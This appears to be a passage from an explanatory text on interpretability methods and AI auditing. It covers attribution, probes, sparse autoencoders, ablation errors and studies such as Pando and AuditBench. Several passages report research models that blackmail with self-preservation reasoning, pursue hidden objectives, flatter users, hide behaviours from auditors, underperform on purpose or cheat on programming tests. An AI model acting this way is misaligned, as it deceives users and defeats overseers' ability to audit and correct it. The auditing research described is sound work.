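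Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input to everything that follows. Suppose the museum model first writes "Today is Friday, so the museum closes at six." If we kept this line but deleted all three sentences from the prompt, the probability of "six" would hardly change. The prompt determined the answer, but the reasoning now repeats the relevant information.

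*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores parts of the prompt and reasoning steps together. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each part or step in turn and records how the log-probability of every later step changes. Each removal takes one pass, so a prompt with 10 sentences and a chain of 90 steps needs about 100 passes. For the museum model, this would show the prompt influencing the line of reasoning and that line influencing the answer.

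Wei and colleagues also asked four open reasoning models to rank their own earlier steps by importance, then removed the top-ranked steps and measured how much less likely the later text became. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's rankings scored 1.8 to 2.5 times as high as the models' best rankings. The test favours AttriCoT, which measures the effects of removal directly, but the size of the gap still suggests that these models are poor at identifying which steps their text depends on.

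The prompt's influence was high at the start of the models' reasoning, then declined, and generally peaked again between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models may be checking a tentative answer against the question, but they haven't yet tested this.

AttriCoT keeps the rest of the chain fixed, so it can't show what the model would have written without a given step. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tests this by having the model rewrite the chain repeatedly from the start of each sentence. This takes much more compute because each attempt generates new text. The model may also restate the missing idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many attempts it takes to eliminate an idea from the chain, then measures how the outcome changes once it is gone.

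The distinction matters when people read a chain of thought as evidence of a model's motives. In test scenarios where a model could use blackmail, its reasoning sometimes included sentences about preserving itself. Macar and colleagues found that these sentences had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

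## What does probing the inside add?

*Internal probing* is the study of a network's hidden units and layers. Two versions of the car detector can have different hidden units but identical outputs, so they are a good test of what probing can add.

### Two networks with one function

The car detector's score is F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃. If s = x₁ + x₂ is the total brightness of the two headlights, two networks that compute this score are:

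Network A: ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) + 0.5·x₃

Network B: 1 − ReLU(1 − s) + 0.5·x₃

Both output exactly F as long as every input lies between 0 and 1, so any explanation of the input-output map is the same for A as for B. But the networks react differently if we force a hidden unit to zero, which is a form of *ablation*. At (1, 1, 1), where the normal score is 1.5, the results are:

| Unit set to zero | Its normal value | Score afterwards |
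|---|---|---|
| A's first unit, ReLU(s) | 2 | −0.5 |
| A's second unit, ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| B's only unit, ReLU(1 − s) | 0 | 1.5 |

Zeroing B's unit changes nothing because the unit is already at zero, but the unit still supports the "yes" by staying off. With both headlights off, its value would be 1, and setting it to 1 at (1, 1, 1) lowers the score to 0.5. Copying in a value from another input like this is called *activation patching*, and it brings back the problem of choosing a baseline, this time inside the network.

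Knowing the wiring can also help predict behaviour outside the tested range. If a faulty sensor reported −0.5 for each headlight, the headlight term would be 0 in network A and −1 in network B. Someone who had read the formulas would know this in advance. An outsider could find out with a single query, but only if they thought to try negative inputs.

Removal methods can also measure an input's effect on hidden units. Zintgraf and colleagues measured how replacing a patch of a photograph changed units deep inside the network. On the car detector, switching off the first headlight lowers A's first unit from 2 to 1 and its second from 1 to 0. The two changes cancel, so the score stays the same and occlusion gives the headlight no credit. In network B, the hidden unit stays at 0. The hidden units therefore show a difference between A and B that the outputs don't, since neither output changes.

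### Using the internals to draw a heatmap

Some methods use a network's internals but still produce an attribution over the inputs. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit shares out its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ·wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢₖ ] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance already assigned to unit k. The fractions for each k add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. This property, called *conservation*, means that the attributions of the inputs add up to the score.

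In network A, the score of 1.5 consists of 2 from the first unit, −1 from the second and 0.5 from the road. The headlights share each unit's relevance equally, so each gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the attributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In network B, the hidden unit is 0 and receives no relevance, so the road gets the whole score and the attributions are (0, 0, 1.5). Conservation holds in both cases, but the second explanation is plainly bad. The road's extra point comes from the constant 1 in B's formula, which receives no relevance under this version of the rule. If constants keep their share, both networks give (0, 0, 0.5), and the remaining point stays with the constants.

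Sundararajan and colleagues objected to this failure of implementation invariance. It might be acceptable if the attributions described how each network works, but nobody could infer from (0, 0, 1.5) that network B contains a unit that switches off when a headlight is present.

*Grad-CAM* works at the last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a *map*, a coarse grid that shows where in the picture it responded. Shahroudnejad describes the method as passing the class score back to this layer to find out how important each map was. The heatmap is

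ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ )

where Aᵏ is the map of filter k, and αₖ is the slope of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all its positions. The ReLU removes places where the evidence counts against the class. For ResNet50, the grid has 7 by 7 cells on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

Both methods are much faster than RISE, but their heatmaps aren't necessarily more faithful. In the insertion and deletion tests by Møller and colleagues, RISE scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM.

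### Naming units and removing them

*Network dissection* tries to find out what a network recognises in a picture by matching hidden units with concepts that people have names for. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the marked areas:

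overlap score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, the program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Among units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people.

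Bau and colleagues also tested the A and B example at a larger scale. They applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, turning each unit into a mixture of all of them. They then adjusted the next step to undo the rotation, so the network's outputs stayed the same. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had apparently favoured units that line up with familiar concepts, but a network can work equally well without them.

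A match with a concept doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this on VGG-16, a classifier they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they zeroed each one. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, although nobody had given the network labels for these things. The researchers then removed units in groups and tested the network on new photographs:

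| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | Not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the network recognises each kind of scene mainly through a small group of units.

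The pictures that activate a unit most strongly can also help show whether it responds to snow or to any white area, which a heatmap can't. However, dissection only finds concepts on its list, and a list of everyday objects and materials would probably not have included the copyright tag that the horse detector relied on.

### Reading information from a layer

Many concepts don't have a unit of their own, so researchers also look for them in whole layers. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the layer contains information about that property. A *concept vector* is a direction in activation space that leads from examples without a concept to examples with it. The slope of the class score in that direction indicates whether more of the concept would raise the score.

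Concept vectors can fail in the same way as gradients. In network A at (1, 1, 1), brighter headlights would raise both hidden units equally, and the increases would cancel. The slope in the "headlight" direction is therefore 0, even though the headlights supply most of the score.

Probes have a different weakness, which is that they can find information that doesn't affect the network's decision. Network A's second unit is 0 when one headlight is fully on and 1 when both are, so a probe could easily tell these cases apart, even though the score is the same in both. In network B, the hidden unit is 0 in both cases, so neither a probe on that unit nor a later step that depends only on it could distinguish them.

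Finding that a model's activations lack some information can thus be more useful to an auditor than finding that they contain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' views. A model that shows no sycophancy in test conversations may still show it in others. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. But it is hard to show that *no* classifier could do this, because a probe can also fail when the information is there in a form too complicated for it to read.

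### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations z as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z ≈ a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + … + aₙ·dₙ, where most of the a's are 0

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and its a is how strongly it is active. Researchers usually call the entries "features", but *latents* avoids confusion with the features of the input. A person or another language model names each latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. The name describes what tends to appear when the latent is active, which isn't the same as what the latent does.

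Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured this difference on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a small network to predict from the latents whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score 116 latents. They then strengthened each latent inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the relative probabilities of the words "wonderful" and "awful".

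The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and they didn't predict the direction of the effects at all. The gap may be partly because the attributions explained the small network, while the interventions changed GPT-2 itself. Even so, this is another case where agreement between methods is weak evidence of their faithfulness.

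*Circuit tracing* is meant to recover a whole chain of computation. It estimates how the latents in one layer affect those in later layers, and draws the result as a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer. To make this manageable, it typically replaces parts of the model with *transcoders*, which imitate a layer's computation using sparse latents. Like a LIME explanation, a circuit diagram therefore describes a substitute for the model and is only as accurate as that substitute.

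### When an ablation misleads

Removing a component seems a more direct test than reading its activations, but it is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a common experiment in which researchers zero one attention head of a language model and check whether the model gets worse at a task. In GPT-2 Small, each layer mixes its heads' results before passing them on. An existing program that Huang checked zeroed values after the mixing, so it removed an arbitrary slice of every head's contribution.

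Huang compared the faulty program with a corrected version on a simple task in which the model sees four words and then must complete a repetition of them. The effects the two versions measured for each head were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Nothing in the faulty program's output would have revealed the mistake.

The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums on an arithmetic task. Accuracy on the sums couldn't fall further, and a head could make the model much less confident about copying without changing its answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which doesn't have this problem.

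With the corrected method, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability on new copying examples by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. These heads clearly matter for copying, but the experiment didn't show that they are specific to it. Removing them affected copying more than arithmetic, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and shrank in a larger run. The ski-resort experiment is more convincing on this point, because removing the 20 units hardly affected the network's overall accuracy.

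A head's output may also never be zero in normal use. Huang points out that part of the measured effect could be a reaction to this unusual value, much as an image classifier can react to a grey square. One way to check would be to replace the head's output with its average, but the study didn't do this.

### Finding a hidden rule from ten examples

Comparisons between internal tools and queries can favour the tools unfairly. If a model would have stated its rule when asked, an auditor who found the rule with a sparse autoencoder didn't need the autoencoder. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed *Pando* (2026) to avoid this problem.

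The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, and another third learned to give false reasons based on other fields. The rest had no training in giving reasons.

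The auditor was itself a language model. It saw ten inputs with the decisions they had received, in most cases together with the output of one tool, and had to work out the rule. A second language model then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The table shows how often its predictions were right, in per cent:

| What the auditor had besides ten examples | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
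|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Nothing, with a tree search as the auditor | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

*Relevance patching* is related to relevance propagation. The *logit lens* translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Each figure is uncertain by about two points.

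Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful, but was worse than no extra help when they weren't. Among the internal tools, only gradients and relevance patching consistently improved on the ten examples alone, gradients by about 3 points and relevance patching by 4 to 6.

The tree search in the last row collects decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. It uses no internal information, yet it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the reasons were false, and within about 3 points in the other two cases. It had an unfair advantage because it assumed that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But its success also shows that the language model left some of the information in the ten examples unused, so part of the benefit of the internal tools may have come from making up for that.

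To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the score each tool gave to each field. For relevance patching, whether the rule used a field explained 56% of the variation in scores, and the field's identity explained 3%. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens therefore mostly showed that the model was processing a field, such as a car's colour, whether or not that field affected the decision.

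Only the tools that trace the output back to the input fields helped. An auditor could learn much the same by changing one field at a time and querying the model again, so the main benefit of access to the model's internals in this experiment was probably that it saved queries. Consistent with this, relevance patching beat the plain auditor by about 10 points with only three examples when the model gave false reasons or none, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew.

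The paper also proves a limit on what any internal tool can add. For the best possible predictor,

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the decision, beyond what the examples and the stated reasons already provide. I is measured in nats, a unit like the bit but based on natural logarithms. If the examples already determine the decision, I is 0 and so is the gain. The lower bound means that extra information never hurts an ideal auditor, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. Real auditors often can't.

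### Hunting for hidden behaviour

Most audits look for something less well defined than a decision tree. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model whose secret objective involved exploiting flaws in how its answers were rated. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to separate the value of particular tools from the skill of the people using them, and nobody can repeat such an exercise with teams that already know the answer. *AuditBench* also cites an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which query access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

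*AuditBench* therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all query-only:

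| Tool | What the model has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continue a raw text, without the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Write the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continue a reply whose first words the investigator has chosen | 51.6% |

In each case, another language model supplied a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. They also need an interface that lets the auditor bypass the chat format, so "query-only" access includes more than ordinary chat.

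Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, the tools lowered the rate by three or four points. The worst tool pushed the models' activations in the direction of honesty. The models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, the investigator wasted time on false leads, and its success rate with this tool was 22.3%.

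Sparse autoencoders did help with some models. One model was biased against regulating AI. In one version of it, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which pointed it towards regulation. It found the bias in 15 of 16 by prefilling with varied prompts. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder showed latents about programming problems, but the investigator never connected these to the cheating. A more capable investigator might have, so these figures may understate what the internal tools can do.

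Later studies confirm that the results depend on the test model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use. All three internal tools helped auditors find a racial bias, but one made an age bias harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that what interpretability methods find in such models depends strongly on how the models were trained. Success rates from one set of test models therefore may not apply to a system in actual use.

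### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to find from the inside, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the prompt. If a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for an active concept that the conversation never mentioned.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that arose without any such training. Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the range is really 2 to 11. After an investigating agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The agent traced the mistake to the parameter names only by editing the prompt.

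Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such investigations and used them to test internal tools. A language model read a conversation and had to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that interpret activations. Two describe activations in ordinary language, and the third is a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

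The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the cause from concepts that happened to be active in the right places.

This is compatible with *Pando*, where the successful tools used gradients, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They excluded methods that alter the model's internals because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. They acknowledge that their test is artificial, since anyone who can query the model could simply make the edit. Internal tools would be most valuable where no edit can answer the question, as when a model may have noticed that it is being tested but doesn't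 mention it. The tools are hard to check in those cases, so their failure in easier ones is a reason for caution.

### How much access should an auditor have?

Casper and colleagues argue that external auditors of AI systems need more than the ability to query them. They want auditors to have *white-box* access, which includes the weights, activations and gradients and the ability to train the model further. They also recommend *outside-the-box* access to materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. As of early 2024, when they wrote, the publicly known external audits of leading models had relied mainly on queries.

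The case for probing inside a network rests on three limits of query access. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. An auditor who sees only the final output can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. And a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with access to a model's gradients can search efficiently for inputs that make it fail. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the inputs it found on the closed models. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also check whether harmful abilities that the developer trained it to suppress come back after a little more training.

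The disappointing results for internal tools apply to only part of the case for white-box access. *Pando*, *AuditBench* and the study by Karvonen and colleagues tested whether internal readings help to explain or predict behaviour. They didn't test gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning, which are useful to an auditor who doesn't know how the model works. That case is therefore fairly strong even if one expects little from sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams.

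It is more doubtful that internal access leads to better *explanations*. Casper and colleagues are right that query-based explanations are often misleading. But an internal explanation can also be wrong, because a program zeroed the wrong numbers or because a latent represents the subject of a prompt without affecting the answer. These mistakes are harder for an outsider to notice than errors in a query-based explanation, because anyone can repeat a query. An auditor who reports an internal finding should at least show that it predicts what the model does on new inputs, and compare it with a serious attempt to get the same answer by queries.

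Studying a similar open model isn't a reliable substitute for access to a model's internals, because Chlenski and colleagues found that attributions carry over poorly from one model to another. Information about the training data could be more useful than either, since many of the shortcuts that explanations have uncovered are visible in the data to someone who knows to look for them.

Developers' main objection to wider access is that models or trade secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers, through an interface that never releases the weights or in a secure room on site. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, and to the confidentiality rules that bind financial auditors.

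A developer could also give partial access through an interface that returns gradients along with the model's answers. This would provide the kind of internal information that helped most in *Pando* without handing over the model. But someone could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of internal values, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure that lets a developer object to a particular request and have somebody else decide whether to allow it.
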